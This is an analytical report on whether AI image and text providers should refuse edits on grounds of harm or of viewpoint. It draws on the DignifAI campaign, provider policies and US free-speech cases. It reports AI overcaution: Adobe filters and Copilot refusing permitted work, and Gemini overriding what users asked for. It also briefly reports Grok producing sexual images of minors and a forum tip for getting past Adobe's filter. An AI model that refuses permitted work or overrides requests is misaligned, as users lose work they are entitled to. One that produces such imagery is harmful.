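# Should generative AI providers be viewpoint-neutral about the edits they allow?

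## The question and the edits that raise it

With a generative AI system, a person can upload a photograph of a stranger, type a sentence, and get back the same picture with less clothing on the stranger, or with more. Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, reported that apps built to remove clothing were growing in popularity. Wallenborn, in *Undressed*, describes how in 2023 minors in the Spanish town of Almendralejo took photographs of clothed girls, the youngest of them 11, from Instagram, used an AI app to make nude versions, and shared these in WhatsApp groups. Since 2025, users of the chatbot Grok have had it put strangers into bikinis. The opposite edit, adding clothes, became a public controversy in early 2024, when users of an internet forum began covering up women in photographs and named the practice DignifAI.

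Many requests like these go to a provider, a company that offers a generative model to users and sets the rules for its use. A refusal happens when the model, or a filter around it, doesn't carry out a request because of a rule or the model's training. The two clothing edits illustrate two grounds for refusal. A provider might refuse because the edit harms the woman in the photograph, or because of the moral outlook the edit expresses, in this case that women ought to dress modestly. A viewpoint-neutral provider would treat requests alike whatever position they took on a subject, so it could refuse on the first ground but not on the second. The question is whether providers should commit to this kind of neutrality.

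### The DignifAI campaign

DignifAI started on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. In *4chan users launched a misogynistic AI-based campaign that's now spreading*, written for the monitoring group Media Matters, Kaplan (2024) traces it to a thread of 30 January 2024, where a user showed what looked like a woman's Instagram post beside a copy in which she wore more clothing. Know Your Meme's *What Is DignifAI?* (2024) dates the idea to 31 January, and Yahoo News' *Anonymous group uses AI to add 'modest' clothing to women in photos* gives the same date for a post titled "Operation/TradAI". The wording differs between the accounts, so there were probably two posts a day apart. "Trad" is slang for "traditional" and refers to a romanticized image of women as homemakers.

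The second post was a manifesto whose writer promised to clothe the women, remove their tattoos and piercings, and lengthen their skirts. Yahoo News found more detailed instructions, which called for loose sweaters, dresses that cover the shoulders, chest, back and knees, and a "feminine and wholesome role" such as gardening, cleaning or looking after somebody. Some edits changed more than clothing. The commentator Ian Miles Cheong posted an adult content creator's picture beside a version in which she was more covered up, thinner and accompanied by several children. Wallenborn notes that the makeovers often enlarged women's breasts, which conflicts with the campaign's call for modesty. People occasionally edited pictures of men too. PetaPixel's *An AI Image App That Puts Clothes on Nude Women* mentions the musician Post Malone without his face tattoos and Elon Musk in a suit on a boat.

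By 8 February Kaplan had counted more than 1,200 posts on /pol/ containing the campaign's name, and nearly 100 threads that appeared to be about it. One user claimed to have a collection of over 1,000 images. The campaign reached a larger audience outside /pol/. Jack Posobiec, a far-right media figure who had promoted the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, announced it on X on 2 February and got thousands of reposts. Paul Joseph Watson of Infowars praised it the same day in a YouTube video that drew over 100,000 views, and Cheong's post reached millions. An X account in the campaign's name passed 30,000 followers. Kaplan found only about 16,000 interactions on Facebook and Instagram. Judging by these figures, a few accounts with large followings did the most to spread the campaign.

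The makers gave conflicting accounts of what they wanted. Some told each other that the aim was "for people to see that a degenerate lifestyle is ultimately fruitless", and the manifesto's writer spoke of bringing decency back into the world. In the same manifesto, as Know Your Meme reproduces it, the writer also promised "unrelenting psychological warfare" and planned to exploit the existing outrage over AI pornography, reasoning that opponents would find it hard to build a counter-argument. The user who opened the 30 January thread looked forward to the women's anger. Others asked posters to include each woman's name so that strangers could tag her. Yahoo News also found participants who said the edits did the women no harm, and others who described the whole thing as a joke to provoke the press.

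The DignifAI campaign combined a moral message about dress with the targeting of named women. This matters when using it as an example, because a person can object to either without objecting to the other. Much of the criticism concerned consent. UltraViolet, a women's campaign group, argued in *Tell Meta, TikTok, and X* that nobody has a right to manipulate women's bodies online, whether by adding clothes or removing them. Kat Tenbarge, a reporter who had covered the campaign for NBC News, told Yahoo News that making images of women without their consent is itself harmful, and that these images aimed to humiliate women for their choices. Nic Coppage, a social worker, said in the same article that the edits take away a woman's power to decide how much of her body others see.

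Other critics objected to the outlook behind the pictures. *How 4chan users are using AI to 'dignify' your thirst traps* (Yalcinkaya, 2024) quotes an X user who observed that men were using AI to undress modest women and clothe immodest ones, and who saw in both a wish to control what women wear. Criticism also came from the right. PetaPixel quotes Kay Smythe of the conservative Daily Caller, who doubted that "slut shaming confident women" would bring dignity to the internet. Most of the targets Know Your Meme mentions were outraged, though at least one found it funny.

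No provider could have stopped any of this by refusing. PetaPixel reports that the campaign's website carried instructions for an offline copy of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and run on a home computer. Requests to such a copy never reach the company behind the model. Kaplan notes that the tool's terms of service prohibited harmful uses, but such terms do not enable anyone to read a request and refuse it. The editors may not even have used AI much. 404 Media reported in *‘DignifAI:’ 4chan Is Editing Pictures to Clothe Women* that it had seen no evidence that people were following the Stable Diffusion tutorials rather than using other tools, such as Photoshop.

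Later that year, somebody was operating DignifAI as a service and receiving requests. Amoakuh (2024), in *Misogynists are using AI to both sexualise tradwives and turn normal women*, describes it as an app, and Wallenborn describes an app and a bot on X. But this service existed to grant such requests, and for mainstream providers DignifAI remains a hypothetical case. The pictures are real, but we have to imagine someone requesting them from a company with a general-purpose model and rules about what edits it allows.

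### Editing a photograph and generating a new picture

In this report, an edit is a change that a user asks a model to make to existing material. For pictures, *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of the task as a transformation that takes a source image and a written instruction and produces an edited image. A system that generates a picture from text alone has no source image.

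Zang and colleagues sort edits into 21 tasks. Thirteen are basic operations, such as adding, removing or replacing an object, retouching a portrait and changing the background. The other eight involve several instructions at once, inference about what the user means, or spatial changes such as moving or resizing an object. All of these categories describe what happens to the image. Undressing a stranger and dressing her are therefore the same kind of task, since both replace one garment or patch of skin with another, and the technical description doesn't capture the moral difference between them.

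An editing model must also leave everything else in the picture alone. Zang and colleagues describe how researchers filter training examples for these models. One check is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values in the original and edited pictures. It helps catch examples where areas outside the edit have shifted. Commercial systems have become good at this. OpenAI advertises ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, as better at changing only what the user asked for. In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), early testers found that it preserved the likeness of people and pets much better than its predecessor.

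An edited photograph therefore keeps most of a real scene, and with it much of a real photograph's credibility. *WildAIGC-Bench*, a 2026 test of how well software can detect AI images, includes a press photograph of Australian ministers that somebody had edited to add luxury-brand clothing and logos. Of 24 predictions for this image, 22 were "real". The benchmark also contains pairs of images, one authentic and one not. Google's Gemini model classified both images correctly in 12 of 24 pairs that merely showed the same event, and in 8 of 20 pairs where one image was an edit of the other. With so few pairs, the gap between 50% and 40% could be chance. The result for the ministers is harder to dismiss, although it concerns a single picture.

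Apart from its credibility, a photograph of a stranger may differ from a generated picture in that it shows a real person, whom others can recognise and who usually hasn't been asked about the edit. *SafeEditor* (2025) is a research system that inspects generated pictures for breaches of a content policy and repairs them. In one example, it finds a cartoon woman with her shirt unbuttoned, rewrites the prompt to ask for "a fully buttoned shirt", and accepts the new picture. The visible change is almost the same as in a DignifAI edit, but the woman is invented.

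OpenAI treated editing images differently from generating them when it added image generation to its GPT-4o model. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists transforming uploaded images among the new capabilities that brought new risks, and warns that the model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. At launch, OpenAI barred users from editing photorealistic images of children but let them generate such images from text, within its other safety limits.

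Editing also requires a provider to check the uploaded image as well as the prompt before applying any rule. The prompt "Remove the tattoos" is the same whether the photograph shows the user or the user's former girlfriend. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a combined analysis of image and prompt, meant to identify malicious edits. Even with both, the provider often can't tell who the person is or whether they agreed to the edit.

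People edit text far more routinely than pictures, although pictures are the more vivid example. The United Nations University, summarising research on how people use ChatGPT, reports that two-thirds of writing tasks involve editing, critiquing or translating text the user supplied, rather than writing something new. A rule about edits therefore applies to essays and letters as well as photographs.

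### Four candidate rules

Users disagree about who should decide which edits are allowed. *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (2024) examined reactions to an AI editing feature in Adobe's Photoshop that had automatic blocks on illicit content. One user worried about fake pornographic images of real people and wanted them censored. Another view in the study was that the blocks also stopped legitimate work. The study treats this as a conflict between dignity and privacy on one side and freedom of expression on the other. Four possible rules settle that conflict differently.

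Under *open discretion*, a provider may refuse any edit for any reason it likes. It owes the user no particular kind of justification.

Under a *moral-message rule*, a provider refuses an edit because of the moral outlook the edit expresses. The provider has to interpret the edit and decide which outlooks it will not help express.

Under a *harm-only rule*, a provider refuses an edit only if it harms, or is likely to harm, an identifiable person, meaning a real individual whom others can recognise in the edited material. The viewpoint behind the request is not a reason to refuse it.

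Under a *lawful-use rule*, a provider carries out every edit that the law allows. The edits it refuses will vary by country and change when legislatures change the law.

Open discretion concerns what a provider is entitled to do, while the other three are policies a provider might follow. A company could claim complete discretion and still choose to refuse only harmful edits. For the same reason, a legal right to refuse an edit does not settle whether refusing it is right, and a good moral argument for neutrality does not show that any law requires it.

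### Eight test edits

The following requests put pressure on the four rules at different points.

1. **Undressing a stranger.** A user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman he does not know and asks for a nude or nearly nude version.
2. **Adding clothes to a stranger.** A user uploads a photograph of a woman in a short dress and asks for the DignifAI treatment: a longer skirt, covered shoulders, no tattoos. She has not agreed to it.
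3. **Removing one's own tattoos.** A user uploads a photograph of himself and asks to see his arms bare. The change to the image is one that DignifAI's makers also wanted, but here the user and the person in the picture are the same.
4. **Changing a person's apparent race or weight.** A user asks for a real person's photograph with lighter or darker skin, or with a heavier or thinner body. That person may be the user or somebody else.
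5. **A satirical image of a head of state.** A user uploads a press photograph of a president and asks for a version that ridicules him. He is identifiable, has not consented and holds public power.
6. **A hate symbol in a history lesson and in a taunt.** A teacher asks for a swastika on an illustration of a 1930s street for a class on Nazi Germany. Another user asks for the same symbol on a photograph of a Jewish classmate's front door, to send to him.
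7. **A sexual drawing of an invented minor.** A user supplies a drawing of a fictional child and asks for a sexual version. No real child appears in the drawing or served as its model.
8. **Rewriting an essay to argue the opposite moral view.** A user pastes in an essay arguing that it is wrong to eat meat and asks for one of equal length and quality arguing that it is not. There is no photograph, and the essay mentions no real person.

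## How providers write and enforce their rules

Suppose a user asks a mainstream image model to lengthen a stranger's short dress, as DignifAI's makers would. Whether the user gets the edited picture depends partly on the provider's written policy, but also on the model's training, its standing instructions, and the filters that check the request and the result. The training, instructions, or filters can block an edit that the policy allows, or let through one that it forbids.

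### The path of an edit request

Users accept a provider's written rules when they sign up. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes these acceptable use policies, which bind users, from model behavior policies, which developers use to shape what a model does. The two often differ. For instance, many developers train their models to give polite answers but don't forbid users to write rude ones.

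The model has learned to refuse certain things before his request arrives. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two main techniques. In instruction fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example prompts with ideal responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or other models rank alternative responses to the same prompt, and the model adjusts towards the ones they prefer. With both techniques, the model generalises from examples rather than consulting a rulebook. If many of the refused examples involved clothes and bare skin, it may refuse the longer skirt as well, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

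The provider then adds standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. Another company can add its own if it builds an app on the model through the provider's API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. The maker of a homework app might instruct the model to avoid pictures of people altogether. Google's developer documentation, in a copy hosted by Apidog, mentions built-in safety filters but leaves the app's owner responsible for understanding who its users are and what harm the app could do. The same model may therefore accept the edit in one app and refuse it in another.

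An input filter checks the prompt, the photograph or both, and can stop the request before the model runs. An output filter checks the finished picture and may catch one that shows more skin than the user requested. According to Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026), the company may review prompts, uploaded material and results, both by machine and by hand.

Enforcement also depends partly on chance. Google admits in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* that making its Gemini chatbot follow the rules is "tricky", because language models can respond differently to the same input, and that Gemini will sometimes break the rules. A user who gets a refusal may succeed by asking again.

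Finally, providers can penalize users. According to the help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict their whole Google account for repeated ones, and allows appeals. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit, or end their access. Anthropic also tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which means its filters stop some requests that its rules permit.

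It is hard to tell from outside which stage produced a refusal. When El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published material about the use of AI in the war in Gaza, Copilot declined twice, citing "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the same material without any warning. El Touny suggests that Microsoft had blocked a sensitive geopolitical topic, and also that a filter may have reacted to violent images. Both explanations fit, but only the first would be a decision about politics.

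Providers can also be laxer in practice than their written rules. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* described pictures that apparently broke the policy of Grok's own maker. Meta's internal chatbot guidelines contradicted its stated policy, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. A Meta spokesman called the guidelines' examples "erroneous" and said the company had removed them.

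A system can also change a request before carrying it out. In February 2024, Gemini produced pictures of people of colour when users asked for historical scenes in which the real people had been white. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, recall that some commentators called the AI "woke", while others blamed clumsy efforts to fight bias and serve a global audience. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people for a time and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where that made no sense. Google's preference about who should appear had overridden what users asked for, but these cases would not appear in a count of refusals because the users still got pictures.

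### OpenAI's change of policy in March 2025

A year later, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, explained how the company had chosen the rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), which describes a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards a more precise approach aimed at "preventing real-world harm". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published the previous month, OpenAI had committed itself to "intellectual freedom" in the document that sets out how its models should behave, and Jang's post applied much the same thinking to images.

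One of Jang's reasons was that employees of an AI lab shouldn't be the arbiters of what people may create. Another was that after every launch they discovered uses they had never imagined. Jang said that broad restrictions always feel safest and are easiest to write, but thought it a mistake to ask whether better memes are worth the risk that somebody will use one to hurt people. That question requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. Jang also argued that companies rarely count what they lose by forbidding something, because they can't see the pictures people would otherwise have made.

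For "offensive" content, the staff asked themselves whether their discomfort came from personal opinion or from potential real-world harm. Jang gives two examples of requests the model used to refuse: "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". She attributes the refusals to a lack of clear guidelines and says they unintentionally implied that these attributes were offensive in themselves.

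This is a good argument against a blanket refusal, because a refusal can also express a moral outlook. It doesn't show that the edits are harmless. The same prompt could come from an actor who wants to see himself heavier before a film role or from a student who wants a heavier version of a classmate to pass around at school.

OpenAI dealt with public figures differently. Jang wanted the rules to apply equally to everyone, regardless of status, and didn't want the company deciding who was important enough for special treatment. OpenAI therefore created an opt-out list for anyone the model could depict. This spares the company from judging who is famous, but people have to know the list exists and ask to be on it. One reader asked under the post what opt-outs would mean for "normal" figures. That is a fair question, because the woman in the short dress has no reason to expect a stranger to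 edit her photograph.

Jang acknowledged the swastika's painful history but declined to ban the symbol completely, because it also appears in educational and cultural settings. OpenAI was working on technical methods to identify and refuse harmful misuse. These methods would allow the teacher's 1930s street scene and refuse the taunt aimed at a Jewish classmate, if they could tell the two apart. For minors, the company "decided to play it safe" and set tighter limits, accepting some loss of creative freedom.

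Jang's "real-world harm" is broader than the harm-only rule, because the victim needn't be an identifiable person. Still, in her question about personal opinion, she comes close to rejecting a moral-message rule outright. The developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the change in a blog post of the same title. He wrote that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it had felt as though "San Francisco cultural values", which he shares, "were being pushed on the entire world". Jang's post contains no figures, so readers can't tell from it how often the old refusals happened or how many disappeared.

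OpenAI has since put more weight on consent. Its guidance *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) barred users from editing pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Read literally, this rules out lengthening someone's skirt, making a classmate look heavier and even satirizing a president's press photograph unless the person pictured agrees. Users could still generate public figures from a text description without consent, unless those figures had asked OpenAI not to allow it. In practice, OpenAI relies largely on the user's word that the person in a photograph has consented.

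Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that in March 2026 the company described further protections for its video model, including controls on the use of a person's likeness and safeguards for teenagers. OpenAI's current general rules, *Usage policies* (2026), have a narrower consent clause than the image guidance, covering the use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clause would allow a cartoon of the president but might not allow a photorealistic edit. OpenAI also bars "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors", which rules out the edit in the heavier classmate case if the system recognises it.

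### The rules in force in late 2026

OpenAI's policies took effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks terms and policies, dates Anthropic's current version to 12 November. Adobe last revised its guidelines in May. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the company behind Grok, dates from August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the main policies. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that this version simplified the language without adding new policies or changing enforcement.

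Meta has spread its rules over several documents, including an *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, a *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1, and the 2024 *Generative AI Editing Disclosures* for Instagram. It also has terms for developers who use its models through an API, and ConductAtlas reproduces the August 2026 version.

The table gives each clause's operative words and the basis on which it excludes content. The basis is subject if the clause excludes a topic whatever the user's position, and viewpoint if it excludes one position on a topic but not others.

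| Provider | Pictures of real people | Hateful or offensive material | Politics and advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Likeness used "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity" (consent, deception) | "hate-based violence"; "harassment" (harm) | "political campaigning", "lobbying" (subject) |
| Google | "non-consensual intimate imagery" (consent) | "Hatred or hate speech" (viewpoint); "the insulting of others" (harm) | "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" (deception) |
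| Anthropic | "non-consensual intimate imagery" (consent); "Shame, humiliate, intimidate" (harm) | "hateful behavior"; "harmful idealization of body weight, shape, or type" (viewpoint, harm) | "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" (deception) |
| SpaceXSI | "Undressing or nudifying real persons"; "portraying them in a false light" (harm) | No clause on hate | No clause on politics |
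| Meta | Instagram: "any photos in which a person other than you appears" (who is in the picture) | Llama 3.1: "discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct" in jobs, credit and housing (harm) | API terms: content that "violates any third-party rights", on any subject (harm) |
| Adobe | "Violate others' privacy rights" (harm) | "highly offensive content that attacks or dehumanizes a group" (viewpoint, harm) | "deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm" (deception, harm) |

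The policies are clearest about sexual pictures of real people. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported the limits that X placed on Grok's edits in January, and SpaceXSI's clause on undressing follows those limits. Edits that add clothes are harder to judge. A longer skirt isn't nudity, but a DignifAI picture that gives an adult performer several children might portray her in a false light. Anthropic's rules forbid shaming or humiliating somebody, whether the picture shows more clothing or less, so the purpose of the edit would matter.

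Meta's editing terms are the simplest. Taken literally, they are also very strict, prohibiting both brightening a wedding photograph and undressing a stranger in a picture. For another feature, which makes AI images of the user, Meta does check who is in the picture (Meta, 2025). Its software converts the uploaded photographs and live photographs of the user into numerical representations of their appearance, then compares them. This can establish that the user is the person shown, but not that somebody else has agreed to the use of their picture.

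None of these companies openly forbids users to express a preference for modest dress, but a few of their clauses do depend on a moral outlook. Anthropic bars content "presenting weight or shape as a measure of a person's inherent worth or discipline". This covers an essay arguing that thin people have more self-control, but not one arguing against that view. Anthropic's reason may well be to prevent harm, since the clause sits beside one on eating disorders, but whether it applies depends on the position the text takes. The same is true of the clauses against dehumanising a group.

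Google, Anthropic and Adobe prohibit pornography even when everyone in it is invented, so they don't follow a harm-only rule. Anthropic extends its ban on sexualising minors to "fictional settings", which covers the drawing of an invented child. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and the swastika in the history lesson is an obvious candidate. The caricature of the president is less clearly allowed, because Google prohibits "the insulting of others". Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation.

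The companies' rules on writing for a cause differ more than their general language suggests. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* gives the example of a request for a letter about how lower taxes can support communities, and states that Gemini "should fulfill your request". Google wants the chatbot to convey an opinion or set of beliefs only when the user tells it to, and accepts that some people will find the results offensive. The essay about eating meat fits easily within this approach, and OpenAI would probably allow it too. But under OpenAI's rules, the tax letter could count as lobbying if the user meant it for a legislator. The restriction also covers letters for higher taxes, so on paper it favours neither side. Anthropic doesn't forbid campaigning as such. Its political clauses concern fake personas, concealed sponsorship, false information and the intimidation of voters, so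 an honest leaflet signed by its author breaks none of them.

Several companies separately promise even-handedness in their models' own answers. OpenAI's models must not pursue an agenda of their own or avoid topics in a way that "may shut out some viewpoints from public life", according to passages quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says people who ask its model Claude about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses". Google wants Gemini to give a range of views where no clear answer exists. In 2024 it also told Gemini not to answer when asked whom to vote for in the US presidential election, as Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported. Adobe and SpaceXSI make no such promise in their use policies, and Meta's clauses on law and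 other people's rights don't address balance.

A provider's promise to give balanced answers doesn't establish how it will handle edits. A user who wants an essay to argue one side doesn't want balance, so the provider treats users evenly by doing an equally good job for those who want to argue the other side. Of the companies' published statements, Google's tax example comes closest to this, although it covers only one side.

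The companies also keep a good deal of discretion. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and it may grant exceptions to approved partners. Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with governments. As the companies describe them, these powers are limited, but the companies decide when to use them.

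### Commercial reasons for strict rules

Jang's remark that broad restrictions feel safest makes commercial sense. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who want looser rules, acknowledge that a provider may want to protect its reputation by avoiding controversial content. A provider with a global audience may also avoid whatever offends people in any region. They criticise the resulting rules as too vague, especially those on hate speech, and in their own tests, chatbots refused 40% of 140 prompts on controversial topics.

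El Touny adds liability as a reason for providers to refuse requests. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A generative model composes its own responses, so a court might treat its provider as a source of the content rather than as a host. A provider, particularly a small company, would lose much less by refusing a request than by facing a large class action. This is an inference from incentives and doesn't show that liability was the reason for any particular refusal.

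A provider that operates in many countries can apply one strict set of rules everywhere or several local ones. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reports that in 2026 Meta cut the list of prohibited activities in its global AI terms from 14 to 8. All six deletions matched practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as some uses of emotion recognition at work. Until then, Meta had applied language drawn from European law to users elsewhere. It was unclear whether Meta kept the prohibitions in its European terms. Anthropic applies at least one rule worldwide, treating everyone under 18 as a minor regardless of local law.

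The case that advertisers influence providers' rules is weaker. El Touny describes news organisations that avoid drastic political views for fear of losing advertising. A provider that depends on advertising could face the same pressure, but one that sells subscriptions has more reason to worry about losing customers.

### Photographers' complaints about Adobe

Adobe's customers have complained at length in the forum thread *Generative Fill Guidelines and Censoring* (2024). The first user wanted to replace some low-cut tops and an old tank top in family photographs, but Photoshop's Generative Fill refused and cited the guidelines. When the same user opened an empty document and asked for a girl in a bikini walking on a beach, the tool generated the image. Another user couldn't get the software to cover nudity to make a picture suitable for more platforms. Both users were trying to add clothes,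 so DignifAI's makers might have run into the same filter, for reasons unrelated to their views on modesty.

Other complaints suggest that the software examined the whole photograph rather than just the part the user wanted to change. One photographer reported that it refused even to edit a patch of sky when the picture included a woman in a bikini. Another user said that the filter mistook creases in people's backs, including those of shirtless men, for cleavage. Users also listed "fingertip", "lace" and "silhouette" among the words blocked in prompts, though none of them appears in Adobe's guidelines. The software refused the prompt "WWII Nazi soldier" from a user who pointed out that an article on the war might need such a picture. A translator was unable to use an Adobe tool on asylum statements that described a government as a dictatorship.

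More experienced forum members defended the company. One argued that Adobe wasn't censoring anybody's photographs, only declining to create new material from them, and that anything users send to its servers could create liability. The suggested workaround was to cover the offending part of the picture temporarily and try again. The photographer replied that even a minute's work per image, repeated over hundreds of images, defeats the purpose of a tool Adobe sells as a time-saver.

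These accounts come from annoyed customers, and nobody in the thread counted the edits that went through. Still, the problem seems to have lasted. A second, merged thread, *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines* (2022), had attracted 188 replies and more than 122,000 views by 2026. In February 2026 a user found that a prompt for a sunny day "overlooking" an alien planet failed until they hyphenated the word. In the thread's opening post, Steven Williams, who photographs classic nudes, asked for clearer guidelines and suggested that Adobe verify professional artists and give them more freedom. Anthropic already runs programmes of this kind for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

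In October 2025, a user in the same thread cancelled an Adobe account because a prompt mentioning the President of the United States had failed, and blamed the company's "liberals". That one refusal wasn't enough to tell whether the rule behind it concerned a subject or a viewpoint. A forum expert answered that Firefly, Adobe's image generator, blocks likenesses of notable people regardless of their politics. If so, the user mistook a rule about a subject for one about a viewpoint.

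## What makes a rule viewpoint-neutral

The Adobe customer who blamed liberals for a failed prompt about the President had probably run into a rule about a subject rather than a viewpoint. American judges have worked on this distinction for decades in cases under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment restricts government, so these cases don't bind a company that sells an image editor, but they show how a rule can favour one side while seeming to treat everybody alike.

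### Subject and viewpoint in American law

A content-based rule restricts speech because of its topic or message. A town's ban on political signs in front gardens is content-based, and a ban on only those signs that criticise the mayor is also viewpoint-based. Courts generally presume that both kinds of rule are unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which few restrictions survive. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

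*Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard"* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts an opinion in which Justice Elena Kagan explains why viewpoint-based rules are worse. Such a rule helps one side of a debate and hinders the other, which distorts the exchange of ideas that people rely on to find the truth. It also suggests that officials acted out of hostility to the message.

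Banning a whole subject can have similar effects. A town that bans all signs about a proposed road helps whichever side benefits from residents not hearing about it. In a 2015 opinion that the blog also quotes, Kagan described the courts' suspicion of content-based rules as a "buffer zone" around viewpoint discrimination. She would relax the test where a rule carries no realistic risk of suppressing ideas. The Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* calls this a radical change to the law, so her view isn't settled doctrine.

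### How the Supreme Court has found hidden viewpoints

In June 1990, several teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, allegedly burned a cross in a black family's yard. The city charged one of them, R.A.V., under an ordinance against displaying symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment in others" on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had limited the ordinance to "fighting words", roughly insults likely to provoke immediate violence, which American governments may ban. The US Supreme Court still struck down the ordinance in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992).

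Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion distinguishes banning a type of speech from banning only some opinions within it. A city may prohibit obscenity, but it can't prohibit only the obscenity that criticises the city government. St. Paul's ordinance made the same mistake with fighting words. It let a demonstrator hold up a sign calling all "anti-Catholic bigots" misbegotten, but barred an opponent from using the same insult against "papists". Scalia wrote that the city had no authority to let one side "fight freestyle" while the other followed boxing rules.

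Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the ordinance was invalid but objected to this reasoning. He thought the city was responding to a distinctive injury, since a burning cross hurts a black family in a way that other insults do not. Scalia called that "wordplay" because only the message made the injury distinctive. Providers face the same disagreement whenever they describe a rule against hateful pictures as a rule against harm. Under Scalia's position, other laws still protected the family. The burning could have broken several of them, and the city had also charged R.A.V. under a statute on racially motivated assaults.

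In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the university had discriminated by viewpoint when it refused to pay the printing bills of *Wide Awake*, a Christian student magazine. The university paid these bills for other student publications, but its guidelines excluded activities that mainly promoted a particular belief about a deity or an ultimate reality. The magazine wrote about subjects such as racism and eating disorders, which other student papers could discuss from a secular perspective at the university's expense. The dissenters objected that the guideline excluded atheist as well as Christian advocacy. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered for the majority that silencing several voices skews a debate "in multiple ways".

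In *Matal v. Tam* (2017; opinions on FindLaw), Simon Tam had named his Asian-American rock band The Slants to reclaim a slur. The Patent and Trademark Office refused to register the name under a clause against trademarks that may disparage people, institutions or beliefs. The government argued that the clause protected every group equally. Justice Samuel Alito conceded that it covered insults to Democrats and Republicans, capitalists and socialists, but still found it viewpoint-based because "Giving offense is a viewpoint". He called it "a happy-talk clause" that would exclude even "Down with racists".

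Kennedy pointed out that by the government's logic, a law that let people praise public officials but not condemn them would be neutral. He also rejected the argument that the office was merely responding to how an audience would feel. Tam meant the name as a badge of pride, but the office had turned it down because some Asian-Americans would be offended by it. All eight justices who took part agreed that the clause was unconstitutional.

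Two years later the Court considered the ban on "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks, which the trademark office had used to refuse the mark FUCT, according to Justia's *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019). In the majority opinion, excerpted by FindLaw, Kagan wrote that the law separates "two opposed sets of ideas", those that fit conventional morality and those that defy it. For example, the office could register "Love rules" but not "Hate rules". In practice, she noted, it had refused "You Can't Spell Healthcare Without THC" and registered "Say No to Drugs – Reality Is the Best Trip in Life".

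The government offered to apply the ban only to marks that were offensive in manner, such as profane ones, but the majority held that the statute's wording didn't permit this. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that five justices expressed no opinion on whether a ban limited to vulgar or profane marks would be acceptable. Alito's phrase about giving offence is therefore a little too broad. People can offend through their opinions or their manner, and a rule that restricts everybody's swearing may not favour any opinion.

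### Consent rules and the 2026 ruling on therapy

The US Supreme Court reached the limit of this line of cases in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for shirts and hats. The trademark office refused because the law bars registering marks that identify a living person without their written consent. The Court upheld this "names clause". It found that the clause depends on content, because an examiner has to check the mark for a name, but not on viewpoint, because the clause applies whether the mark praises or mocks the person.

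Elster objected that people consent more readily to flattery than to mockery. The Court accepted that a law with neutral wording can discriminate "in its practical operation" but saw little sign of that here, since people may withhold consent for many reasons. It noted that the office had also refused "Welcome President Biden" and "I Stump for Trump". These refusals show that the office enforced the clause against flattering marks too, but not that a president would be as willing to approve an insulting mark as a flattering one.

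The holding is narrow. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion relied on the long history of restricting names in trademarks. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that government may withhold a benefit on reasonable, viewpoint-neutral grounds when the scheme necessarily depends on content, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Vidal v. Elster (2024)*. The refusal denied Elster only the advantages of registration, and he could still sell his shirts.

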